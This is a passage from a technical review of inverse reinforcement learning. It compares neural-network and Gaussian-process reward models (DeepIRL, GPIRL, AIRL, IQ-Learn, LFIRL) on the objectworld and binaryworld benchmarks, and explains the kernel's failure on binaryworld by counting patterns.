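| Expert's choices | r_A − r_B without decay | r_A − r_B with decay |
|---|---|---|
| A in 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| A in 300 of 400 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| A in 4 of 4 | no limit | 1.48 |

The prior has a large effect with four demonstrations and almost none with 400. It also selects one pair of rewards from the many that fit equally well. If 300 of the 400 demonstrations choose the same option, the selected rewards are about 0.55 and −0.55, because that pair has the smallest sum of squares among those that fit.

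Hidden layers make it much harder to tell what the prior implies about rewards. A Gaussian process's kernel directly gives the correlation between the rewards of two states. A preference for small weights favours smoother functions overall, but its effect on the rewards of any two states depends on the whole network.

### Convolutional networks and spatial features

DeepIRL applies the same small network to every cell of a grid. According to the final version of the paper, this is equivalent to a simple fully convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across a map of inputs to produce a map of outputs. In basic DeepIRL the filters are one cell wide, so a cell's reward depends only on that cell's features.

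Those features contain a lot of human work. "Distance to the nearest red object" describes the area around a cell, and someone had to decide that it might matter and write code to calculate it. A filter three cells wide can take the neighbouring cells as input directly. Two such layers cover a 5 × 5 area and three cover 7 × 7, enough to detect an object up to three cells away. The input can then be a plain map of where the objects are, and the network can learn the spatial features along with the reward.

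The error signal has the same shape as the reward map, with one visit difference per cell, so the training loop stays the same. Gleave and Toyer credit DeepIRL with learning rewards in gridworlds from pixels. Wider filters have more weights, which must be learned from the demonstrations.

GPIRL has no equivalent step. Its kernel compares two lists of features, so with raw maps as input it would compare them cell by cell. A cell with a red object two steps to its left would look quite different from a cell with one two steps to its right, although both are the same distance from red.

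### What a query and a training step cost

Once training ends, the computation per state depends on the network's size but not on the number of demonstrations. With ten features, the three-unit network needs 42 multiplications per state whether it learned from ten paths or ten thousand. The final version of the DeepIRL paper therefore recommends the method for systems that keep collecting demonstrations for as long as they operate.

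GPIRL's cost does grow with the demonstrations, because they add inducing points and the cost of inverting the kernel matrix is cubic in those. At ten billion operations per second, and ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Inducing points | Operations | Time per inversion | Memory for the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.1 seconds | 8 MB |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 100 seconds | 800 MB |

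Over 1,000 training steps, the total rises from under two minutes to about 28 hours.

Wulfmeier and colleagues say this cubic scaling applies to every query, which overstates the problem. GPIRL must invert the matrix at each training step because the kernel changes, but after training it can calculate K_uu⁻¹u once and store it. Evaluating a new state then requires only its similarity to each inducing point, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 points makes a query ten times slower. A query still takes far more computation than it does with the small network, but the gap is much narrower than it would be under cubic scaling.

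### The planning cost that remained

Replacing the Gaussian process with a network left step 2 unchanged. Both GPIRL and DeepIRL solve the whole MDP at every training iteration, because the expected visits change whenever the rewards do.

On small problems, planning takes more computation than any other step in both deep maximum-entropy IRL and GPIRL. A 32 × 32 objectworld has 1,024 states and five actions, and each action can lead to about five cells. One sweep of the Bellman recursion therefore takes roughly 26,000 multiplications, and 100 sweeps take about 2.6 million. Running the 25-weight network on every state takes about 18,000. Inverting GPIRL's matrix takes more multiplications than planning only above about 137 inducing points.

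In objectworld, Levine and colleagues tested with up to 128 demonstrations of eight steps each, which can visit several hundred different cells. The network is therefore faster at the upper end of that range, but with only a few demonstrations the difference would hardly be noticeable.

Planning limits problem size long before the network does. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so dividing each into only ten values gives 10¹⁴ states. The recursion also requires the probability of every outcome of every action, which nobody knows for a robot handling unfamiliar objects. Replacing the Gaussian process with a network made it possible to represent rewards for such problems, but training the network required another way to estimate the expected visits.

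### Guided cost learning: sampling paths

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from sampled paths instead of calculating it exactly. If q(path) is the probability with which the robot's current policy produces a path, the estimate from M samples is:

Z ≈ (1/M) · Σ exp(total reward of path) / q(path)

Dividing by q corrects for the policy producing some paths more often than others. In the two-branch example, suppose the learned rewards are equal but the current policy takes A nine times in ten. Without the correction, the expected share of A would be 0.9 and the signal on A would be 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15, so training would lower the reward of the branch the expert prefers. With the correction, nine samples of A have a total weight of 9/0.9 = 10 and one sample of B has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, so the expected share of A is 0.5 and the signal is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25.

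The estimate is unreliable if the policy rarely produces paths that the current reward makes likely. Finn and colleagues therefore alternate between running the policy on the robot, using the new samples to update the reward, and moving the policy a limited step towards higher reward. Their method updates the reward during a single policy search, whereas earlier methods solved for a policy inside each reward update. It also learns a local model of the robot's movements from the samples, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities.

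Estimating Z from samples introduces a new way for training to fail. If no sample comes near a demonstrated path, training can raise that path's reward indefinitely without changing the estimate. Finn and colleagues found that this happened often with small batches, and they prevented it by adding the demonstrations to the samples.

They also consider weight decay too weak for their networks, which have about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters, because different weights can have drastically different effects. They therefore penalize abrupt changes in the reward's slope along a path. For tasks with a goal, another penalty favors rewards that rise steadily during each demonstration. These penalties encode assumptions about the reward's shape, as the kernel does in GPIRL.

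On a real PR2 robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, the success rates were:

| Task | Hidden layers in the reward model | Earlier sampling method | Policy learned along with the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish in a rack | Yes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | Yes | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | No | 0% | 0% | not reported |

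The pouring results are good evidence that a nonlinear reward can be necessary. The policy that the robot learned along with the reward usually worked, but a new policy trained on the finished reward failed about two times in three. Finn and colleagues say that the rewards for complex skills tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. Discarding the reward is fine for imitation, but then it can't be reused elsewhere, which is the main reason to infer one.

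### Adversarial IRL: training a classifier

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the problem into classification. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from those of the current policy π. The classifier's probability that an action came from the expert must have this form:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

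The learned part is f. Suppose π picks A and B equally often in the two-branch example. With equal numbers of expert and policy samples, the expert accounts for 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 60% of the A choices and 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 33% of the B choices. The formula gives these figures when exp f is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The difference in f is then ln 3 ≈ 1.10, as before.

The policy next trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. This reward is +0.41 for A and −0.69 for B, so the policy learns to pick A more often. Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than 50% on either branch. An unrestricted classifier would then contain no information about the reward, but f still differs by 1.10 between A and B because the formula accounts for π separately.

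AIRL alternates between collecting paths, training the classifier and improving the policy, so it never solves the MDP exactly. In problems with several steps, however, f converges to the log of the expert's action probabilities. This measures how good an action is in the training environment, including its later consequences, so it can be wrong if the environment's dynamics change.

Fu and colleagues address this by splitting f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a shaping term:

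f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

They prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if actions have deterministic outcomes, the true reward depends only on the state, and the connections between states meet a technical condition. Without the split, their learned rewards sometimes only encouraged copying the expert and failed when the environment changed.

### IQ-Learn: reading the reward from Q

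Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, object that adversarial methods are often unstable and sensitive to small implementation details. Their alternative runs the Bellman equation backwards. DeepIRL starts with a reward r and has to search for the matching Q. If one starts with Q, the reward follows from a subtraction:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · (expected V of the next state)

For example, if Q is 5, the next state's V is 4 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. The policy also follows from Q, through the same soft Bellman formulas that DeepIRL uses. One network for Q therefore represents both the reward and the policy, and there is no inner planning problem to solve.

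IQ-Learn adjusts Q to maximise:

E_expert[φ(r(s,a))] − (1 − γ)·E_start[V(s)]

Raising Q for the expert's actions increases the first term, and the second term prevents Q from rising everywhere. The function φ(r) = r − r²/4α penalises large rewards, so it acts as a prior. Without this penalty, the objective in the two-branch example is proportional to the log-likelihood and again gives a difference of 1.10. With continuous actions, the sum inside V becomes an integral that is hard to calculate, so the method uses a separately trained policy network to approximate it.

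With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 and GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, scored 233. The expert scored 5,313. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, IQ-Learn's rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that IQ-Learn's rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to transfer. Q depends on everything that can happen after an action, so moving an object several cells away can change the correct Q for a cell whose own features stay the same, while DeepIRL's reward network would give the same output for that cell. IQ-Learn avoids planning by not learning the explicit reward function that the transfer test was designed to evaluate.

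### What current methods do

Recent work treats IRL as a problem with two levels, where an outer level fits the reward to the demonstrations and an inner level finds the policy for that reward. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways to handle this:

- solve the inner problem again for each reward update, as DeepIRL does
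- take one policy step per reward update, as Zeng and colleagues did in 2022 with a method called ML-IRL
- calculate how the best policy would change if the reward changed, and use that in the reward update

Sevriukov and colleagues develop the last option. The direct method needs a matrix with one row and one column per policy weight, or 100 million entries for 10,000 weights. They replace it with a compressed version, which would have 500,000 entries if it kept 50 rows. However, their derivation assumes that the inner problem is solved exactly, and the algorithm still optimises the policy before each reward update. They tested it on pole balancing and a simple linear control problem.

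*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the alternation. Its method, LFIRL, first trains a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action through many small corrections. These corrections show which nearby actions the expert would be more likely to take. Since log P(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and V doesn't depend on the action, they also give the slope of Q with respect to the action. LFIRL fits Q to these slopes, calculates V and then obtains the reward by subtraction, as IQ-Learn does.

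The slopes determine Q only up to an unknown constant b(s) in each state. Adding b(s) to Q changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential shaping and cannot be ruled out with any amount of MaxEnt data. Chen and colleagues choose constants that keep the implied rewards small and make Q zero in states where the task has ended. This choice is another prior. Leaving out the constants made the results worse on all their tasks.

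They compared training times, in hours, and the average correlation between learned and true rewards over six tasks:

| | AIRL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | LFIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 | 6.88 | 9.76 | 0.43 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 9.55 | 13.72 | 18.42 | 1.87 |
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 4.83 | 14.88 | 18.52 | 1.71 |
| Average correlation | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

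IQ-Learn and ML-IRL were both slower than AIRL here, so simplifying the loop doesn't guarantee faster training. All methods were given the same number of steps, so the times mostly reflect how long each step takes, not how quickly a method reaches a good reward. IQ-Learn's average of 0.53 is far below its 0.99 on Hopper, so its Hopper score is weak evidence of how it performs on other tasks.

LFIRL's speed depends on having enough demonstrations. It learns Q from the neighbourhood of the expert's recorded actions, and its performance fell when Chen and colleagues cut the demonstrations to half and then a quarter.

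## Which model did better on objectworld, and with how much data?

GPIRL learned a good objectworld reward from fewer demonstrations than DeepIRL, but DeepIRL performed as well once it had more. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the two methods directly in 2015, when they introduced DeepIRL. Other experiments on the benchmark give a better idea of how much data each method needs, although they rarely use exactly the same version of the task.

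### The task

Levine and colleagues introduced objectworld together with GPIRL in 2011. Objectworld is a 32 × 32 grid in which the agent can step in any of four directions or stay put. Each action has a 30% chance of sending the agent in a different, random direction.

Objects lie on random cells, and each has an outer colour and an inner colour. A cell's reward is positive if it is within 3 cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of an object with outer colour 2, negative if only the first condition holds, and zero otherwise. The inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors that don't affect the reward.

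Later versions often use 50 objects. With two outer colours, about half of the cells are then within 3 cells of colour 1, and roughly a quarter of those are also within 2 cells of colour 2. There are therefore many more cells with a penalty than with a positive reward, and a good policy has to reach the rewarded cells without spending long in the penalised ones.

The learner gets either continuous or discrete features. The continuous features are the distances to the nearest object of each outer and inner colour. The discrete features turn each distance into 32 yes/no statements ("less than 1 cell", "less than 2 cells" and so on).

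| Colours | Continuous features | Continuous features that matter | Discrete features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 128 |
| 12 | 24 | 2 | 768 |

The discrete features make the reward easier to learn because they include thresholds at or very near the distances where it changes. The learner only has to find the right combination of features, whereas with continuous features it also has to find the thresholds.

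### GPIRL with 4 to 128 demonstrations

Levine and colleagues gave each method between 4 and 128 paths of eight steps, and repeated every test on eight random grids. They compared GPIRL with methods including linear MaxEnt and FIRL, their own older method, which builds rewards from combinations of yes/no features and assumes a perfect expert.

With 16 or more paths, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. Sixteen paths contain 128 steps, so the expert had visited at most an eighth of the grid. Linear MaxEnt and FIRL also improved with more data, but they still performed worse than GPIRL. In a second test with 32 paths, GPIRL continued to perform well as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. At 12 colours, 22 of the 24 distances are irrelevant, so this is good evidence that the kernel's feature weights discount the irrelevant ones.

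The simulated expert chose its actions from a MaxEnt policy, as GPIRL assumes. This put FIRL at a disadvantage, since it treats every mistake as deliberate. Linear MaxEnt also assumes a MaxEnt expert, so GPIRL's lead over it is a fairer measure of what the Gaussian process contributed.

Levine and colleagues also published full result tables and their code, which made independent reruns much easier. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022) used the same toolbox and settings in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With continuous features, they found that GPIRL did about as well as linear MaxEnt when given up to eight paths, and much better when given more. A flexible reward model therefore seems to need somewhere between 8 and 16 short paths to outperform a linear one on this task.

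With discrete features and fewer than 32 paths, a linear method actually beat GPIRL. This was W-MaxEnt, which Bui and colleagues had designed. It also learns a weight μ(s) for how random the expert is in each state:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a) / μ(s))

The larger μ(s) is, the more likely the modelled expert is to make mistakes in state s. Adding the same weights to GPIRL improved it substantially when there were eight paths or fewer. With so little data, changing the expert model mattered at least as much as changing the reward model.

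*Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also suggests that GPIRL is the better choice for small state spaces with few expert examples. Another kernel method typically performed about 5% worse than GPIRL on the paper's simulated tasks. The comparison didn't use objectworld, and it left out neural networks as unsuitable for the application.

### BNP-FIRL and noisy demonstrations

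In 2013, Choi and Kim tested BNP-FIRL on 10 random grids, with 10 transfer grids for each. Each path had 20 steps. The rewards were 1, −2 and 0, and each object had a single colour.

On objectworld, BNP-FIRL and GPIRL performed about equally well when the expert always acted optimally, and both did better than FIRL. When the expert followed the optimal policy but took a random action 20% of the time, BNP-FIRL did better than GPIRL.

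Choi and Kim conjecture that their expert model handles noise particularly well. They may be right, but the reason isn't obvious. An expert that picks one of five actions at random 20% of the time makes each particular mistake with probability 4%, no matter how much value the mistake loses. Under both expert models, the probability of a mistake instead falls exponentially with the value it loses. For example, if a mistake loses 5 units of value, the MaxEnt expert is about 148 times less likely to choose it than the better action.

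The reward model may also explain the difference. One careless step into the penalty region is evidence for a milder penalty there, and a Gaussian process can adjust the reward around that spot. A short list of rules can't do this without changing the reward in many other cells. BNP-FIRL also averages over many sampled rewards, while GPIRL uses a single best estimate. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which of them helped.

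BNP-FIRL described the reward with four rules, whereas FIRL needed 21:

| Learned rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Colour 1 closer than 3 cells, and colour 2 closer than 2 | 8.61 |
| Colour 1 closer than 3, and colour 2 not closer than 2 | −11.53 |
| As in the previous row, and colour 3 closer than 9 | −7.29 |
| Colour 3 not closer than 9 | 0.51 |

The first two are exactly the rules that Choi and Kim used to define the reward. The other two involve colour 3, a distractor, but they distort the reward only slightly. In cells less than 9 from colour 3, the weights add up to 8.61 in the good region and −18.82 in the penalty region, so the penalty is 2.2 times the bonus, compared with 2 times in the true reward. BNP-FIRL had an advantage because its list of atomic features included the correct thresholds.

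### DeepIRL against GPIRL

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared a network with two hidden layers to GPIRL and linear MaxEnt, both on the training grids and on new random grids. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy with 30% random actions.

GPIRL learned a good reward from only a few demonstrations. DeepIRL needed more demonstrations, but then quickly reached about the same EVD, with both continuous and discrete features. Linear MaxEnt could not represent the reward well. DeepIRL never had a clear lead on this task, and Wulfmeier and colleagues describe its performance as "commensurate" with the best existing methods.

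The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so readers can only estimate where the two curves meet. It also reports no new run of BNP-FIRL on objectworld. Wulfmeier and colleagues instead cite the 2013 finding that BNP-FIRL performed about as well as GPIRL, but that finding came from different demonstrations and reward values.

The main comparison was also easier than it looks, because the 2015 description has only one distance per colour and no inner colours. With two colours, both distances matter, so the model has no irrelevant features to ignore. In the 2011 version with two colours, two of the four distances were irrelevant.

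Wulfmeier and colleagues ran separate tests with more distractors. Both methods were robust, but the network showed slightly more overfitting as the number of distractors grew. They left out the figures for lack of space, so the size of the difference is unknown. Its direction is what one would expect, since GPIRL has an explicit penalty that encourages zero weight on irrelevant features and the network has only general weight decay. They suggested dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, as a possible remedy.

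They argue that the extra data requirement won't matter for robots that collect data autonomously, and that it will matter more that the network needs less computation. This is reasonable for a car that records its human driver every day, but much less convincing when someone has to demonstrate the task on purpose. A robot can collect its own sensor readings, but IRL needs examples of an expert's behaviour, which people had to provide in Finn and colleagues' PR2 experiments.

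### Learning from a raw map

In another test, Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the distances with an input that recorded only which object, if any, was in each cell. A five-layer network, with 3 × 3 filters in its first two layers, had to learn the spatial relationships from this input.

The network that learned its own features needed more demonstrations than the one given distances, because it had more parameters to learn. With enough demonstrations, it performed nearly as well. It could not be expected to do better, since the true reward is a direct function of those distances.

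The architecture probably prevented a perfect score, because two layers of 3 × 3 filters cover only a 5 × 5 square. If distance means straight-line distance, as in the 2011 version, the square contains only 25 of the 29 cells within a distance of 3. The network would miss a colour-1 object exactly three cells above, below, left or right.

This test is the best argument for the network on objectworld, because GPIRL relies on someone supplying the right distances.

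### Later tests of DeepIRL

*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) tested DeepIRL on a 32 × 32 objectworld with 50 objects and eight-step paths, using a network with only three units per hidden layer. The network generalised very well with 8 to 256 paths, but with 512 its EVD rose significantly and varied a lot between the five runs.

More data shouldn't make a well-trained model worse, so this looks more like a problem with the optimisation or the expert model than a limit on what networks can learn. Kalweit and colleagues' methods overtook DeepIRL above 256 paths, but they learn a separate reward for each state and action, so they can't transfer a reward to a new grid.

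They also tested linear MaxEnt with 1.7 million recorded steps, and its EVD was still 11.58, compared with 0.09 for their most accurate method. Part of the gap arises because their simulated expert matched the assumptions of their own methods but not those of MaxEnt. Still, extra data doesn't remove the limits of a linear reward.

*CWAE-IRL* (2019) reports a less favourable result for DeepIRL on a 10 × 10 grid, using an existing implementation without changes. The network overestimated the reward in various places and tended to give negative rewards to cells that the demonstrations rarely visited. The negative rewards arise because a cell the expert never visits has a demonstrated count of 0 but a positive expected count, so DeepIRL's error signal pushes its reward down. GPIRL receives the same signal, but its prior pulls the reward of unfamiliar states back towards 0. The evidence is a visual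 comparison of reward maps, so it is hard to tell how much the errors would affect behaviour.

The October 2026 experiments of Rusu and colleagues used 50 objects, 16 repeats and four transfer grids. Their reward model learns a single point in feature space and makes the reward fall with distance from it:

r(s) = −½ d²

Here d is the distance between the state's features and the learned point, measured in hyperbolic space, a curved space where a ball's volume grows exponentially with its radius. This model beat both DeepIRL and linear MaxEnt on the training and transfer grids and did especially well with few demonstrations. It still beat them as the number of objects rose from 8 to 50.

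The hyperbolic model can't represent objectworld's reward exactly, because along a straight line between two sets of features, its reward never falls below the lower of the two end values. For example, a cell at a distance of 1 from both colours has a true reward of +1, and a cell at distances of 4 and 8 has a true reward of 0. Halfway between these two sets of distances, at 2.5 and 4.5, the true reward is −1, but a model that matched the true rewards at both ends would have to give at least 0.

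A network with two hidden layers can approximate all three values, so DeepIRL probably did worse because of how it was trained or because it had too many parameters for the data. Rusu and colleagues' other experiment, on the paths of museum visitors, fits this explanation. Their network had 1,601 parameters and was trained on only 18 paths, while the other models had 15 parameters each. The trained network treated the distances to different exhibits as almost independent, although a network can represent interactions between them.

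These later tests of DeepIRL support the view that the network can struggle with little data. None of them included GPIRL, so they don't show how a Gaussian process would have done under the same conditions.

### Why the scores don't line up

The experiments differ in several ways that affect the results:

| Experiment | Steps per path | Simulated expert | Policy scored by EVD |
|---|---|---|---|
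| Levine and colleagues | 8 | MaxEnt | Optimal |
| Choi and Kim | 20 | Optimal, or random 20% of the time | Optimal |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | Not given | Optimal with 30% random actions | Optimal |
| Kalweit and colleagues | 8 | Action-based, using Q* | Random choices weighted by value |
| Rusu and colleagues | Not given | Policy for the true reward | Both kinds |

The amount of data in a demonstration depends on its path length. Fifty demonstrations contain 400 steps in the 2011 version and 1,000 in the 2013 version, so a claim like "GPIRL needs 16 demonstrations" applies only to eight-step paths.

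The choice of policy changes EVD. Suppose the true rewards of two options are 2 and 1, and a method learns 20 and 10. The usual EVD is 0. If the policy instead chooses at random with MaxEnt probabilities, it earns an average true reward of 1.73 when those probabilities come from the true rewards and 2.00 when they come from the learned ones. The EVD is then −0.27, so the wrong reward scores better than the true one. If the method learns 1 and 0.5, the EVD is 0.11. Scores like those of Kalweit and colleagues therefore depend partly on the scale of the learned reward, which does not affect the original score.

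Even the reward rule varies between papers. Jin and colleagues, whose layered Gaussian process did better than GPIRL on their version, describe the two distances as 1 and 3 steps instead of 2 and 3. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) changes much more of the task. Its "ObjectWorld" is a 10 × 10 grid with four actions and 16 yes/no features, and its experts have linear rewards, such as liking red objects and disliking blue ones. A linear model can represent such a reward exactly, so good results on that version don't show whether a method can learn the nonlinear rewards of the original objectworld.

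## Why did the Gaussian process struggle on binaryworld?

GPIRL's kernel gives similar rewards to states with similar features. That works in objectworld, where most small changes in distance to an object leave the reward unchanged. In binaryworld, a gridworld from Wulfmeier and colleagues' DeepIRL paper, changing one feature often turns the best reward into the worst. GPIRL did clearly worse than the neural network there.

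### The task

Each cell of the grid is red or blue at random. A cell has nine yes/no features, which record its own colour and the colours of the eight cells around it. The reward depends only on how many of the nine are blue:

| Blue cells | Reward | Number of patterns | Share of all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 130 | 25.4% |
| 4 | +1 | 126 | 24.6% |
| 5 | −1 | 126 | 24.6% |
| 6 to 9 | 0 | 130 | 25.4% |

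There are 2⁹ = 512 patterns, all equally likely. A single cell's colour is a weak predictor of the reward. The average reward is −0.05 if the middle cell is blue and +0.05 if it is red. Even eight of the nine colours may not be enough to determine the reward, because if four of those eight are blue, the reward is +1 when the last cell is red and −1 when it is blue.

Jin and colleagues contrast binaryworld with objectworld, where states with the same reward form separate clusters when plotted by the two distances that determine the reward. Binaryworld has no such clusters. Two patterns with four blue cells are both worth +1 even if they differ in eight of their nine colours, and changing a single colour can change the reward from +1 to −1.

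### The 2015 results

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared DeepIRL with GPIRL, linear MaxEnt and BNP-FIRL on the training grids and on new random grids. DeepIRL significantly outperformed the other three. GPIRL needed many more demonstrations to get a good score, and BNP-FIRL did worse than they had expected. As with objectworld, they plotted the scores but did not tabulate them.

The paper also shows the reward maps that three of the methods learned from 128 demonstrations. DeepIRL's map was highly accurate. GPIRL's map was too smooth overall, and it was accurate for some of the patterns GPIRL had already encountered but inaccurate for new ones.

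A linear model was unlikely to do well on this task. The least-squares linear fit to the 512 rewards is about 0.055 × (red cells − blue cells). It predicts its highest reward, 0.49, for an all-red neighbourhood, whose true reward is 0, and only 0.055 for a neighbourhood with four blue cells.

Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute BNP-FIRL's poor performance to its use of logical conjunctions, and say it would take 2⁹ of them to describe the reward accurately. Fewer would be enough, because patterns worth 0 need no rule. One rule for each pattern with a nonzero reward makes 252, and a list of overlapping rules might be shorter. Conjunctive rules are still a poor fit. A rule that leaves out one of the nine cells covers patterns with that cell red and patterns with it blue, so it can never cover only patterns worth +1. Choi and Kim's prior also favours short lists of rules. With nine atomic features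 and α = 1, the expected number of composite features under the Indian buffet process is about 2.8.

Binaryworld comes from the same paper as the method that did best on it, so an independent test is useful. Jin and colleagues ran GPIRL on binaryworld while testing their layered Gaussian process. GPIRL performed satisfactorily on the training grids but significantly worse than the layered version on new grids, so its weakness was not specific to the 2015 setup.

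Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues extended binaryworld to experts with different goals in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their method also uses a neural network for the reward, but they compared it with two earlier methods for multiple intentions and not with GPIRL, so their results aren't evidence about the Gaussian process.

### Similar patterns have different rewards

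Wulfmeier and colleagues explain GPIRL's result by saying that its kernel cannot correctly relate the rewards of states with similar features. They don't quantify this, but the calculations below, which are not from their paper, do so by counting patterns.

Take a pattern with four blue cells, worth +1. It has nine neighbours, meaning patterns that differ from it in exactly one cell:

- Turning one of the five red cells blue gives five blue cells, worth −1.
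- Turning one of the four blue cells red gives three blue cells, worth 0.

Of the nine patterns that differ from a +1 pattern in one cell, five are worth −1 and four are worth 0. Of the 36 that differ in two cells, 20 are worth +1 and 16 are worth 0, so they are a better guide to its reward. The average reward keeps alternating in sign as more cells change, but GPIRL's kernel gives rewards a positive correlation at every distance, with the highest between the nearest patterns.

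To see what this does to a prediction, suppose a Gaussian process has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each one-cell change halves the correlation. Two neighbours of the same pattern differ from each other in two cells, so their correlation is 0.25. If the model has the exact rewards of all nine neighbours, its prediction works out as one sixth of their sum:

| Blue cells in the pattern | True reward | Sum over the nine neighbours | Predicted reward |
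|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +6 | +1.00 |
| 4 | +1 | −5 | −0.83 |
| 5 | −1 | +5 | +0.83 |
| 6 | 0 | −6 | −1.00 |

An agent that trusted these predictions would seek out cells with three or five blue cells in their neighbourhood and avoid those with four. Each prediction has a variance of 0.25, which is a standard deviation of 0.5. For a pattern with four blue cells, the true reward is more than three and a half standard deviations from the prediction, so the model's uncertainty estimate is wrong as well as its reward prediction.

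More data makes this worse if the kernel is fixed. Given the exact rewards of all 511 other patterns, the model predicts −18.9 for a pattern that is worth +1. The small position noise that GPIRL adds to its inducing points would change this to about −1.6, which still has the wrong sign. However, GPIRL learns its kernel, so the next thing to check is whether that can fix the problem.

### Why the feature weights don't help

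In objectworld, GPIRL could reduce the weights on distances that didn't matter. In binaryworld, all nine cells matter equally, so there are no irrelevant cells to down-weight. Setting the weight on one cell to 0 would force the model to give the same reward to two patterns that differ only in that cell, even when their true rewards are +1 and −1.

The warped kernel doesn't help either. A yes/no feature has two values, so the S-shaped curve can only change the distance between them, which the feature's weight already does.

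Splitting the reward into interactions explains the difficulty more generally. Any function of nine yes/no features is the sum of a constant, nine single-cell effects, 36 two-cell interactions and so on, up to one interaction among all nine cells. An interaction among k cells depends only on whether the number of blue cells among them is even or odd. Over the 512 equally likely patterns, these parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the reward.

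The even orders contribute nothing, because swapping red and blue everywhere turns four blue cells into five and so reverses the sign of every reward. The odd orders divide the variance as follows. The last column gives the share that a kernel expects before seeing any data, if each one-cell change halves its correlation:

| Order | Number of interactions | Share of the reward's variance | Share expected by the kernel |
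|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5.5% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 84 | 9.4% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 126 | 14.1% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 36 | 21.9% | 0.12% |
| 9 | 1 | 49.2% | 0.0004% |

The other half of what the kernel expects lies in the constant and the even orders, where binaryworld has nothing at all.

Under this kernel, the prior variance of an individual interaction shrinks by a factor of (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3 with each order, so the nine-cell interaction gets 1/3⁹ = 1/19,683 of the variance of the constant. Yet this one interaction makes up almost half of the reward's variance. A Gaussian process can learn something that its prior makes this improbable, but the data has to rule out every simpler explanation first.

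Lowering the correlation makes the prior favour low orders less strongly. If a one-cell change reduces the correlation to 0.1 instead of 0.5, the variance falls by only 18% per order, and the nine-cell interaction gets about a sixth of the constant's variance. At a correlation of 0, all interactions get the same variance. No choice of weights makes the prior favour the high orders, because (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) is never greater than 1 when the correlation ρ is between 0 and 1.

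### A very short length scale gives a lookup table

A correlation near 0 means a very short length scale, so the reward can change completely over a very small distance in feature space. The model then stops making the misleading predictions, but it also stops generalising. It can store a separate reward for every pattern it has evidence for, and it predicts the prior mean of 0 for all the others.

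This fits Wulfmeier and colleagues' description of a model whose rewards are right for some familiar patterns and wrong for new ones. They also say that GPIRL needs many demonstrations because it has to estimate the reward of all 512 combinations. The excessive smoothness suggests that GPIRL wasn't acting purely as a lookup table and that its kernel still spread some reward between neighbouring patterns.

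A lookup table needs a lot of data. On a 32 × 32 grid, and treating the neighbourhoods as independent, the number of different patterns an expert would come across is roughly:

| Different cells visited | Patterns seen | Share of the 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 60 | 12% |
| 256 | 201 | 39% |
| 512 | 324 | 63% |
| 1,024 (the whole grid) | 443 | 86% |

Even this is optimistic. A good expert spends most of its time on cells worth +1 and avoids those worth −1, so the demonstrations would contain fewer different patterns than a random sample of cells. A half-filled table still has some use, because a prediction of 0 is correct for about half of all patterns.

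GPIRL struggled on binaryworld because it lacked a way to infer the reward of one pattern from the others. It had enough computing time to store all 512 patterns. With one inducing point for each pattern, inverting the kernel matrix takes about 134 million operations, or around a hundredth of a second at ten billion operations per second. A 5 × 5 neighbourhood would have about 34 million patterns, so storing them all would also be impractical.

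### Local kernels in theory

The general argument predates both IRL methods. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) criticise learning methods whose predictions depend mainly on nearby training examples, including Gaussian processes. Such a method needs examples of each rise and fall in a function, even if the whole function follows a simple rule. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux had already argued in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* that the amount of variation in the target function is what matters. Wulfmeier and colleagues cite the 2007 paper as a reason to expect GPIRL to struggle, and binaryworld is a good test of that prediction.

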